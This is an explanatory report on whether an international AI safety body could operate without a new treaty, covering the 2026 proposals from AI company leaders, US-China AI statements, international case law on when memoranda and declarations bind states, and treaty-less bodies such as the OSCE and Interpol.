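# Can an international AI body be built without a new treaty, and what could bind its member states?

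## What does "without a new treaty" mean, and who has proposed such a body for AI?

An international body is a standing organisation or forum through which governments agree on standards, share information and, in some cases, inspect one another. Most of the famous ones are based on a treaty, such as the United Nations Charter or the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A few influential bodies have never had a founding treaty, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

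In mid-2026 the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each called for some international arrangement on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. They wrote at length about testing and risk but very little about law, so it is unclear whether governments would need a new treaty to build what the three leaders describe and, if not, what would stop a member state from ignoring the rules. The answers depend on what "treaty" and "binding" mean, and people use both words loosely.

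### What counts as a treaty

The usual definition of a treaty comes from Article 2(1)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. The article defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, "governed by international law", in one document or several, "whatever its particular designation". A charter, a protocol, an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding is therefore a treaty if the governments behind it meant to take on legal obligations toward each other.

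The phrase about international law keeps two kinds of document out. One is the ordinary contract, as when a government rents an office from another government under local property law. The other is the political commitment, a promise between governments that they do not intend as law. Most summit communiqués are political commitments. (A separate convention of 1986 deals with agreements to which international organisations are parties.)

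Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires the parties to carry it out in good faith, and Article 27 bars a state from using its own law to excuse a breach. So a state is still in breach if its parliament refuses to pass the legislation needed to comply.

American usage is narrower. Article II of the US Constitution lets the president make "treaties" only if two thirds of the senators present agree, and American lawyers tend to reserve the word for agreements that went through that vote. The United States also enters many internationally binding agreements without the vote, which American lawyers call executive agreements. Under the Vienna definition, a written executive agreement with another state is a treaty. So an American official who promises "no treaty" may be promising only that the Senate will not hold a two-thirds vote. The United States signed the Vienna Convention itself in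 1970, but the Senate has never approved it. American officials still treat much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law.

### Three senses of "binding"

A recurring rule in the 2026 proposals is that nobody may release a frontier model until independent testers have examined it for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

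If twenty governments write this rule into an agreement and mean it as law, the rule is *binding in international law*. If one of them then lets a company release an untested model, that state has breached its obligation to the other nineteen. They can demand that it stop and claim reparation for any harm they have suffered. The company has not breached the agreement, because the agreement binds only the states.

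Suppose instead that one country's legislature passes the rule as a statute. The rule is now *binding in domestic law* and applies directly to the developer, so a regulator can block the release and a court can fine the company. A treaty on testing would almost certainly require each party to pass such a statute. But the statute alone gives other countries no legal claim, so if the legislature repealed it next year, no foreign government could allege a breach.

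The rule can also be *binding in practice* only. For example, the states that make advanced chips might sell them only to countries whose developers test. A country with no testing law and no treaty duty to adopt one would be free to refuse, but it would test because it would otherwise go without the chips.

These can overlap. A testing law in a very large market is domestic law, but it also puts practical pressure on foreign developers, who have to comply if they want to sell there.

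### The puzzle, and the four ways out

With these definitions, "binding without a treaty" looks like a contradiction. If governments write down a promise to each other and intend it to bind them legally, they have made a treaty, whatever they call it. (Oral promises and formal one-sided declarations can bind a state too, but they are a thin basis for a standing organisation.) Someone who wants a binding AI body and no new treaty must therefore have in mind one of the following, or a mixture:

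- an existing treaty that already reaches AI or that its parties could extend, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024;
- national laws that the participating governments pass in parallel;
- pressure, through trade, finance or access to technology;
- an agreement that binds internationally but avoids the US Senate's two-thirds vote.

The last of these is a new treaty in the international sense, although American usage doesn't call it one. Of the items on the list, only it and the existing treaty give one government a legal claim against another. National laws and pressure may change more behaviour, but a state can change its mind about them without breaking a promise.

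### Why look for another route at all?

The usual complaint about treaties is that they take too long. Negotiators began work on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1973 and finished in 1982, but it did not take effect until 1994, after enough states had ratified it (given their formal consent). The United States has never joined. Under the US Senate's two-thirds rule, 34 senators can block a treaty even if all the others support it. In 1999 the treaty banning nuclear tests got 48 votes in the Senate, with 51 against, and it has still not entered into force.

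AI developers add that their technology moves faster than governments can make rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies use. He argues that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre in the several years that Congress can take to act. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to revise its tests perhaps every quarter. At that pace, a treaty that spelled out the tests would be out of date before anyone ratified it.

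This argument is open to some reasonable objections. Amodei's complaint is about Congress, and a domestic testing law has to pass Congress too. Treaties can leave technical detail to an annex or a committee. Frightened governments can also move quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it entered into force in October. Slowness counts more against a detailed treaty negotiated in calm conditions than against treaties in general.

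### What the companies and their staff proposed

OpenAI spoke first, on 13 May 2026, hours before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, told reporters that OpenAI would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane thought the body could resemble the IAEA and could be set up by connecting the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes other countries are creating.

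An agency like the IAEA is legally very different from a network of testing institutes. The IAEA was created by a treaty, and its inspectors can enter nuclear plants because states have signed further agreements to admit them. A network of testing institutes needs no treaty and could work under a memorandum that leaves every government free to disregard the results. In his reported remarks, Lehane does not explain how the network would grow into such an agency.

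OpenAI wrote only briefly about such a body the following month. Its public policy agenda of 3 June (OpenAI, 2026) included "international governance bodies" in a short list of more ambitious ideas for policymakers to begin considering. In OpenAI's *Built for Broad Benefit*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, went further. They want an international organisation that would, among other things, make it possible for the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". That would be much harder than comparing test results, because a state that slows down while its rivals do not gives something up, so it will want to know what would make them keep their commitments.

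The next occasion was a closed-door lunch on 17 June, the last day of the G7 summit of large democracies at Évian in France. Public accounts of it rely on anonymous sources and OpenAI's own briefing. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), drawing on CNBC, reports that Amodei told the leaders that cooperation should cover structured access to frontier models and trade in chips and critical components, and should exclude China. Altman called for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted standards for testing. PYMNTS attributes the exclusion of China to the technology executives as a group, but Amodei is the only named speaker reported to have called for it. OpenAI had argued for including China five weeks earlier, so the executives may have been less united than PYMNTS suggests. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister,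 reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

Days before, the US government had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models on national security grounds. PYMNTS connects this order to European and Canadian fears of an American "kill switch". The order also shows that one government can exert practical pressure without an international body, since it changed what people in every other country could use.

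Altman's proposal had become stricter by 1 July, when he published it in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes it as making AI available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a body that certifies countries as well as companies and uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Certifying a country, or jurisdictional certification, means finding that its laws and their enforcement meet an agreed standard. The proposed forum was no longer only for discussion. It could withhold access from countries that refused its rules, which would make those rules binding in practice.

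It is harder to tell whether there would also be a legal obligation. Altman named three models: global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. Aviation safety and the IAEA rest on treaties, but financial standards come largely from bodies without one. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while companies train frontier models inside data centres with little outside visibility. A treaty alone would not solve that problem. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges the G7 to accept the companies' offer, bring governments and civil society into the standard-setting and make the results enforceable. "Enforceable" could refer to a treaty, a statute or a threat to withhold chips, which would require quite different negotiations.

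Amodei's essay is much more precise about domestic law than about arrangements between states. Domestically, he wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Internationally, he wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards, and membership would be their incentive to change.

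Amodei writes only one sentence about legal form, saying that sovereign states would coordinate with one another and that each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The wording rules out a supranational regulator but little else. It suggests a loose political arrangement, which may be what he means, but it is also compatible with a treaty. States make treaties by using their sovereign authority, and a government bound by a dozen of them would still describe itself as having full authority over its affairs.

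Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. It proposes an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices securities brokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first submit frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them would become a condition of deployment in the US market, and the framework could cover frontier models from any country. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

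This plan would work without any other government's agreement. A Chinese or French developer who wanted American customers would have to pass an American test. Hassabis hopes the framework would "spur the international community to reach a consensus", but he does not say what that consensus would be. Axios sums up the three executives' plans as an FAA, a FINRA and an IAEA for AI, and of those three bodies only the IAEA is an organisation of states.

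The last of the summer's proposals came in late July, when staff at the frontier companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signers worry that AI will soon accelerate AI research beyond human understanding or control, and they argue that every company and every country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, comparing the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

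Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The signers name no organisation, members or legal instrument. They ask for the means to pace AI and leave any agreement to use them for later. Yet the problem they describe is the strongest argument in any of these documents for obligations between states. If each country does not slow down because it expects the others to race, a domestic law that it can repeal will do little to reassure the others.

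In another policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development "should slow or stop", and to build voluntary standards with other companies "with or without government support". These standards would be promises between companies and would not bind any state unless governments later adopted them.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The executives all want the United States to lead, but President Trump opposes most of what they want it to lead. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said that AI, which he calls "super intelligence" or SI, was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*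 (2026), which took the quotes from White House pool reports, states that he named no specific rule or proposal. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the speech as a rejection of global regulation in particular.

An executive agreement doesn't need a two-thirds Senate vote, and export controls don't need a treaty vote at all, but both need the administration's support. While the president opposes international rules, that opposition is the first obstacle and the Senate is the second.

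China's government publicly takes the opposite position. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which relays Chinese official accounts. Beijing is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's support for global rules is general, and falls well short of agreeing to join a US-led forum or to let foreign testers examine Chinese models.

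The two governments have nonetheless agreed on a few narrow things. During Trump's May visit they agreed to hold an official dialogue about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By September it had become a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After the Shenzhen meeting he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions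 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These look like political commitments, judging by the public accounts. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview, and the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the meeting, as EconoTimes reports it, mentions no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on. A signed text could change that reading, depending on its wording and what the two governments intended.

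## When does a declaration or memorandum bind a state even though nobody calls it a treaty?

When two governments disagree about whether a text between them is legally binding, courts ask whether both intended it to be. Judges infer that intention from the text's wording, the circumstances in which the governments drew it up, and how they behaved afterwards.

A document's title counts for little in deciding whether it is a treaty. Gabon argued that a document called the "Bata Convention" had fixed its border with Equatorial Guinea. In May 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's main court for disputes between states, held that the document was not a treaty. The vote was 14 to 1, according to Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a law firm's summary. Some of the document's terms suggested that the two governments might have meant to be bound, but the governments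 had never put it into effect and had kept negotiating about the border for decades. The judges added that several indications pointing the same way can count for more than any one of them alone.

### Communiqués, minutes and memoranda in court

In May 1975 the Greek and Turkish prime ministers issued an unsigned joint communiqué in Brussels about their dispute over the Aegean seabed. It said they had decided that the International Court of Justice should resolve the question of the continental shelf, and Greece sued on that basis. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the Court held that no rule of international law prevents a communiqué from being a binding agreement. Greece's case still failed because Turkey had consistently talked of submitting the dispute jointly, and the Court concluded that the prime ministers had not committed either country to let the other sue alone.

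Even the minutes of a meeting can bind a state. In December 1990, Bahrain's foreign minister signed minutes of a meeting with his Qatari and Saudi counterparts about a dispute over islands and maritime boundaries. The minutes allowed the case to go to the International Court of Justice if Saudi mediation had not succeeded by the following May. When Qatar sued, the minister said that he had thought he was signing a political statement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not let him make a binding agreement about territory on his signature alone. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court held that the minutes listed commitments both governments had accepted, and that a minister who signs such a text cannot later claim it was only a political understanding.

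*Somalia v. Kenya* (2017) concerned a 2009 memorandum of understanding in which the two countries agreed not to object to each other's submissions to a UN commission on the continental shelf. A Somali minister signed it with the prime minister's written authority, and a few months later Somalia's transitional parliament voted it down. The judges nevertheless held that it was a treaty and bound Somalia. One clause brought it into force on signature, so it did not need a parliamentary vote. Kenya had also registered it with the UN, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. A technology minister with similar authority could bind a country in the same way by signing a memorandum on AI testing that contained the same clause.

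Governments can also sign a formal declaration without being legally bound by it. In 2002 China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, in which they "undertake" to settle their disputes by peaceful means. When the Philippines later took China to arbitration, China refused to take part but argued in a public paper that the declaration obliged the Philippines to negotiate instead. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2015. It looked for a clear intention to create rights and obligations and found evidence that the signatories had no such intention. During the negotiations, a Chinese spokesperson had described the text as a political document, and after signing it the governments kept working toward a binding code of conduct.

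The newest case is the most worrying for anyone who drafts informal documents. In 2022, Rwanda and the United Kingdom began their scheme for sending asylum seekers to Rwanda with a memorandum that was expressly not legally binding. The UK Supreme Court ruled the removals unlawful in November 2023, and the two governments then replaced the memorandum with a treaty, according to a separate opinion in the later Permanent Court of Arbitration case. A new British government abandoned the scheme in 2024. It asked Rwanda to give up two payments of £50 million, due in April 2025 and April 2026, and on 13 November 2024 it sent a diplomatic note with the details in an annex. Rwanda replied the next day that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". Three months later, after Britain announced measures against Rwanda over the war in Congo, Rwanda tried to "rescind" the arrangements and then sued for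 the money.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026), the arbitrators found that the two notes the states had exchanged did not, on their own, clearly amount to an agreement. They therefore examined the emails, the successive drafts and each side's record of a telephone call between ministers. According to Rwanda's own record of the call, once Rwanda approved a text, it "would be legally binding for both parties". A majority held that the exchange of notes had amended the earlier finance agreement and that Rwanda could not withdraw its consent unilaterally. The majority also treated Rwanda's attempt to rescind as evidence that there had been something to rescind. Britain also pointed out that Rwanda had deleted a sentence from an early draft that would have made the text non-binding.

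Officials who put together an AI arrangement by email and telephone will leave the same kind of record. They may welcome a finding that the text is binding, but they should anticipate that possibility.

### One testing clause, drafted twice

Take the rule on testing frontier models before release. Governments that want it as law might write:

> **Article 4.** Each Party shall ensure that no developer in its territory releases a frontier model before an accredited body has tested it. Any Party may refer a dispute about this Article to arbitration. This Agreement shall enter into force thirty days after the fifth ratification, and the depositary shall register it with the United Nations.

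Governments that want the same conduct without the legal duty might write:

> **Paragraph 4.** Each participant will seek to ensure that no developer in its territory releases a frontier model before an accredited body has tested it. Participants will discuss any differences among themselves. This arrangement will take effect on signature. It does not create rights or obligations under international law.

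As long as every government keeps its promises, a developer might notice no difference between Article 4 and Paragraph 4. If one government stops, the others have a legal claim under Article 4 that they can take to an arbitrator, while under Paragraph 4 they can complain, retaliate lawfully or leave.

Drafters in many foreign ministries reserve "shall", "Party" and "enter into force" for treaties and use "will", "participant" and "take effect" in other documents. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, for instance, uses "will" almost throughout. But this is only a convention, and not every country follows it. A British note to Rwanda used non-treaty wording, referring to an "understanding" that would "come into effect", yet it helped to amend a binding agreement.

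Clauses requiring ratification or arbitration are stronger evidence that a text is binding. Ratification gives parliaments time to approve a legal commitment, so requiring it makes little sense in a political text. An arbitration clause makes little sense there either, because arbitrators need a legal dispute to decide. Registration is weaker evidence, because one government can register a text over another's objection, as Qatar did with the Doha minutes. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before the International Court of Justice or any other UN organ. But the Court held in the Qatar case that an agreement registered late, or not at all, is no less binding.

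The last sentence of Paragraph 4 matters most in deciding whether the document is binding, though international lawyers currently disagree about whether a sentence like that should always be decisive.

### The International Law Commission's attempt to draw the line

The International Law Commission is a group of 34 lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to clarify and develop international law. Its texts are not binding, but courts often cite them. In 2023 it took up the topic of "non-legally binding international agreements", with one of its members, the French lawyer Mathias Forteau, preparing the drafts as special rapporteur. A UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session and delayed the work by a year. In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted the first five draft conclusions.

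The drafts cover written agreements between states, between international organisations, or between the two, which "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement falls into this class depends on what the participants intended. If they do not state their intention expressly, the reader has to weigh all the indications together, case by case. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, the statement that introduced the drafts, Fife (2026) uses *Somalia v. Kenya* to explain why the label "memorandum of understanding" cannot settle whether an agreement is binding.

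As adopted, draft conclusion 5 covers only statements that an agreement is not binding, and treats them as "normally sufficient" to identify the parties' intention. Forteau had proposed that an express statement by all the parties that the text was or was not binding should be "sufficient". The word "normally" allows for texts that contradict their own disclaimer, for example by including an arbitration clause copied from a treaty. Some members wanted the disclaimer to create a presumption that the text is not binding. Others objected, as Fife reports, that this would let governments disclaim a text that otherwise reads like a treaty. Members also resisted the reverse inference, that a text without a disclaimer must be binding. The sensible course for a government that does not want to be bound is to include a disclaimer and keep the rest of the text consistent with it.

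The drafts extend to agreements made by government agencies, so they would cover a memorandum between national AI safety institutes, such as those OpenAI's Chris Lehane wants to connect. ILC members disagreed about documents that mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, gives the examples of two codes of conduct on crime at sea. Their signatories declared them non-binding except for one provision each, on mutual assistance in one code and on consultations in the other. Forteau had written that a single binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, but after members raised these examples he promised to deal with such cases in the commentary. Governments might well want an AI declaration whose only binding provision is a duty to report serious incidents. If Forteau's original view prevails, they would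 have to take the entire declaration through their domestic treaty procedures.

Forteau is to propose the list of indications next year. Some members have warned against relying too heavily on the Gabon judgment, because the dispute there was about whether a text was a treaty or an unfinished draft. The Commission has barely begun to consider the indirect legal effects of non-binding texts. Members broadly accept that such a text can help to interpret an existing treaty, but they are more cautious about estoppel, which can stop a state from going back on a position that another state has relied on. Britain made an argument of this kind against Rwanda as a fallback, but the majority did not need to rely on it.

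The Council of Europe's committee of foreign-ministry legal advisers (CAHDI) has been working on the same subject since an expert workshop in 2021. Its approach is more practical than the Commission's. It has been asking governments how they draft and handle these texts so that ministries can compare practices. They need to do so because internal rules are uneven. Russia has adopted some, according to Santalova, while Slovenia and France are still developing theirs.

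### Can a state bind itself by speaking alone?

In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The following year the French president and two of his ministers announced publicly that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept them or give anything in return. The Court inferred a lot from the statements, since France had boycotted the proceedings and had never described its announcements as legal obligations. Because France had now promised what the two countries wanted, the Court closed the cases without deciding whether the tests had been lawful.

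The International Law Commission turned the case law into ten Guiding Principles in 2006. Under these, a declaration binds a state only if it is public and shows a will to be bound. The speaker must have authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have it automatically, and other ministers may have it within their own field. The terms must be clear and specific, and if their meaning is in doubt, the narrower reading applies. The state cannot revoke the declaration "arbitrarily". Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

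The leading AI powers could, in principle, each declare that no developer in their territory will release an untested frontier model. Parallel pledges like these have worked before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with a matching Soviet pledge. The two countries pulled back thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty. But there were no inspections, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out the pledge.

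The 1991 pledges are usually regarded as political, and under existing case law, parallel AI declarations might be too. In a 1986 border case between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court refused to treat a remark by Mali's president as a binding promise, because the two countries could have signed an ordinary reciprocal agreement if they had wanted to be bound. France's position in 1974 was different because it was addressing the whole world and had no obvious partner to sign with. The United States and China could sign an agreement with each other, so if they made separate declarations instead, a court might well conclude that they had chosen not to be bound.

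Governments could say explicitly that they intend a declaration to bind them. When Egypt issued its declaration on running the Suez Canal in 1957, it described the text as an international instrument and registered it with the UN. An AI power could do the same, and could add that its promise lasts only while the other powers keep theirs. If the governments negotiated such declarations together and issued each in return for the others, they would start to look like an exchange of notes, and therefore like a treaty.

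Even an explicit declaration would be less firm than a good treaty. A treaty can set a notice period for leaving, but what counts as withdrawing a declaration "arbitrarily" is unclear until a court rules, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. Reading declarations narrowly also leaves gaps. When France resumed nuclear testing underground in 1995, the Court dismissed New Zealand's request because the 1974 case had been about atmospheric tests. A pledge about "releasing" models might likewise leave a company free to use an untested model internally, where some of the worst risks could arise. A declaration also cannot impose duties on another state without its consent. Parallel declarations could therefore replace an agreement on a simple prohibition, but they would be a poor way to create a body with members, a budget and inspectors.

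### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Around the May summit in Beijing, there was talk of a US-China "protocol" on AI safety. The two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue, but they do not appear to have concluded a protocol. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' reactions, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes the protocol talks as worth watching. She thinks China has reason to support a "best practices" text on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, writes that the summit underscored the need for a real dialogue.

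The United States and China agreed on more during Xi's visit to Washington in September and announced it in separate statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to the White House, the two countries "established" the Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up the incident channel. The Chinese government's version is nearly identical, but it uses the term "AI" and says the two sides agreed to establish the dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the results as "consensus", a word Chinese officials often use for political understandings.

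Under the *Aegean Sea* judgment, these statements could record a binding agreement even though they are unsigned, but they contain very little that could bind either state. A state can fulfil a promise to "exchange views" simply by attending a meeting. The promise to set up an incident channel is more concrete, yet neither government published a duty to use it, a definition of an incident, a date of entry into force or a way to settle disputes. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. President Trump's comments in September are also evidence against a legal commitment. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

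At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), but they announced no signed text for AI. The military memorandum could be binding or not, depending on its terms. Neither government has published a text of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions either. On this evidence, the dialogue and the channel are political commitments.

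A short agreement could make the channel legally binding. The original Washington-Moscow hotline rests on a brief memorandum of understanding from June 1963, which entered into force on signature and which the United States published among its treaties. In 1971 the two countries also committed to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. A US-China memorandum that defined a serious AI incident and required each side to report one within a set time would follow the same pattern.

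### The accord of 29 September

Four days after Xi's visit ended, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of the leading American AI companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list the other signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. The companies are to take four voluntary steps, which include adopting "robust internal controls", working with an independent external auditor to check those controls, and setting up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it.

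Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". It cannot be a treaty, however solemn its language, because only one signer represents a state. In 1952, Britain argued before the Court that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two governments, but the judges held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company. The accord would not count as a non-binding international agreement under the International Law Commission's drafts either, because the drafters deliberately left out private entities.

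Nothing in the reports suggests that Trump's signature was a unilateral promise by the United States to other countries. He has the authority to make one, and he posted the text publicly, but the reported steps are for the companies to take.

The accord is also weak in domestic law. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* describes it as not legally enforceable, and the signers wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. A company that falsely told investors it had an external auditor could be liable for deceiving them, but that liability would come from ordinary American law that predates the accord. If Congress enacted the four steps, they would become binding in domestic law. For now, a signatory could drop its auditor without breaking any promise to a foreign government.

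## Can an international body exist without a founding treaty?

An international body can exist without a founding treaty. Interpol, through which the world's police forces exchange information, operates under a constitution that no parliament ratified. The UN General Assembly has created dozens of bodies by resolution, and several well-known international institutions are legally Swiss associations or foundations. All of them can hire staff and spend money. It is much harder for them to obtain immunity outside the country where they are based, and harder still to send inspectors to a state that objects.

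### What legal personality is for

A standing body needs legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Under a country's law, it lets the body employ people, open a bank account, rent an office and go to court. Under international law, it lets the body make agreements with governments and bring claims against them.

The leading case arose after militants in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, in September 1948, and the UN wanted to claim compensation in its own name. No clause of the UN Charter gives the organisation international personality, but the International Court of Justice advised in 1949 that the UN had it, because the UN could not otherwise do the work its members had given it. On this reasoning, a body's personality depends on what its members set it up to do and does not require an express clause.

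Whether the founding text is law may still matter. In its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations, the International Law Commission defined such an organisation as one that states establish by a treaty "or other instrument governed by international law". A resolution of an existing organisation can meet that definition, but a purely political text is hard to fit within it.

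### The OSCE, founded on a political commitment

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has operated for three decades without a founding treaty. It has 57 participating states, a secretariat in Vienna and staff in several countries. It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The 35 leaders who signed the Act stated in its text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty under the UN Charter. Governments followed the Act with a series of conferences and added permanent offices after the Cold War. They renamed the conference an "organization" from 1995, but specified that the new name did not change its status.

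The governments knew this left their staff exposed. In 1993 they had agreed in Rome that each country would use its own law to give the institutions legal capacity and immunities. Austria passed a statute, and President Clinton issued an executive order in 1996, but many other states did nothing. A working group finished a draft convention on the OSCE's personality and immunities in 2007. Russia and several other states refused to adopt it without a founding charter, which the United States did not want, and the convention remains a draft. Some lawyers argue that the OSCE has acquired international personality anyway, since governments keep making agreements with it. Austria signed a headquarters agreement with it in 2017, which suggests that the OSCE has the capacity to sign one.

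In practice the OSCE hires people, holds money and signs contracts, but its legal protection varies by country. Where national law gives it none, it has to negotiate protection with the government. For example, it sent its first monitors to Ukraine in March 2014 but didn't sign a memorandum on their status with the government until April, and parliament then had to ratify it.

The OSCE's states have also shown that inspections do not require a treaty. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, a political commitment, each state had to accept up to three inspections a year of military activity on its territory, and inspectors could enter within 36 hours of a request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in the summer of 1987. The inspectors work for the participating states, not for the OSCE. The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm Document, is also a political commitment.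 When Ukraine used it in February 2022 to ask Russia about the troops on Ukraine's border, Russia did not answer.

### Interpol, whose members never ratified its constitution

Interpol began in 1923 as a commission of police officials. Its general assembly adopted the present constitution by a vote in 1956, and no government signed or ratified it. Existing members stayed in unless their governments objected within six months. Under Article 4, a country joins by delegating an "official police body". The UN at first treated Interpol as a non-governmental organisation and began to deal with it as an intergovernmental one only in 1971. Interpol now has 196 member countries.

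Interpol needs to keep its police files from around the world secret, but its seat is in France, where a 1978 data-protection law raised the possibility that French officials could inspect them. In a 1982 headquarters agreement, France accepted that the files were inviolable, and Interpol accepted an independent commission to check how it handles personal data. An AI body would face the same problem if it held unreleased models or details of how to misuse them. Few governments or companies would hand these over if the host country's authorities could search the building.

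Interpol gained immunity country by country. In 1981 an American appeals court let Leon Steinberg continue his suit against Interpol in Washington over information that misidentified him as a wanted criminal. President Reagan gave Interpol immunity from suit by executive order in 1983, and President Obama protected its property and archives from search in 2009. In 2022 another appeals court relied on Interpol's immunity to reject a claim over one of its notices.

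Interpol cannot arrest anyone. Its best-known product, the red notice, is a request to police to find a wanted person, but each country decides what legal effect the notice has. Interpol staff can help with an investigation in a member country only if that country invites them.

### Bodies created by existing organisations

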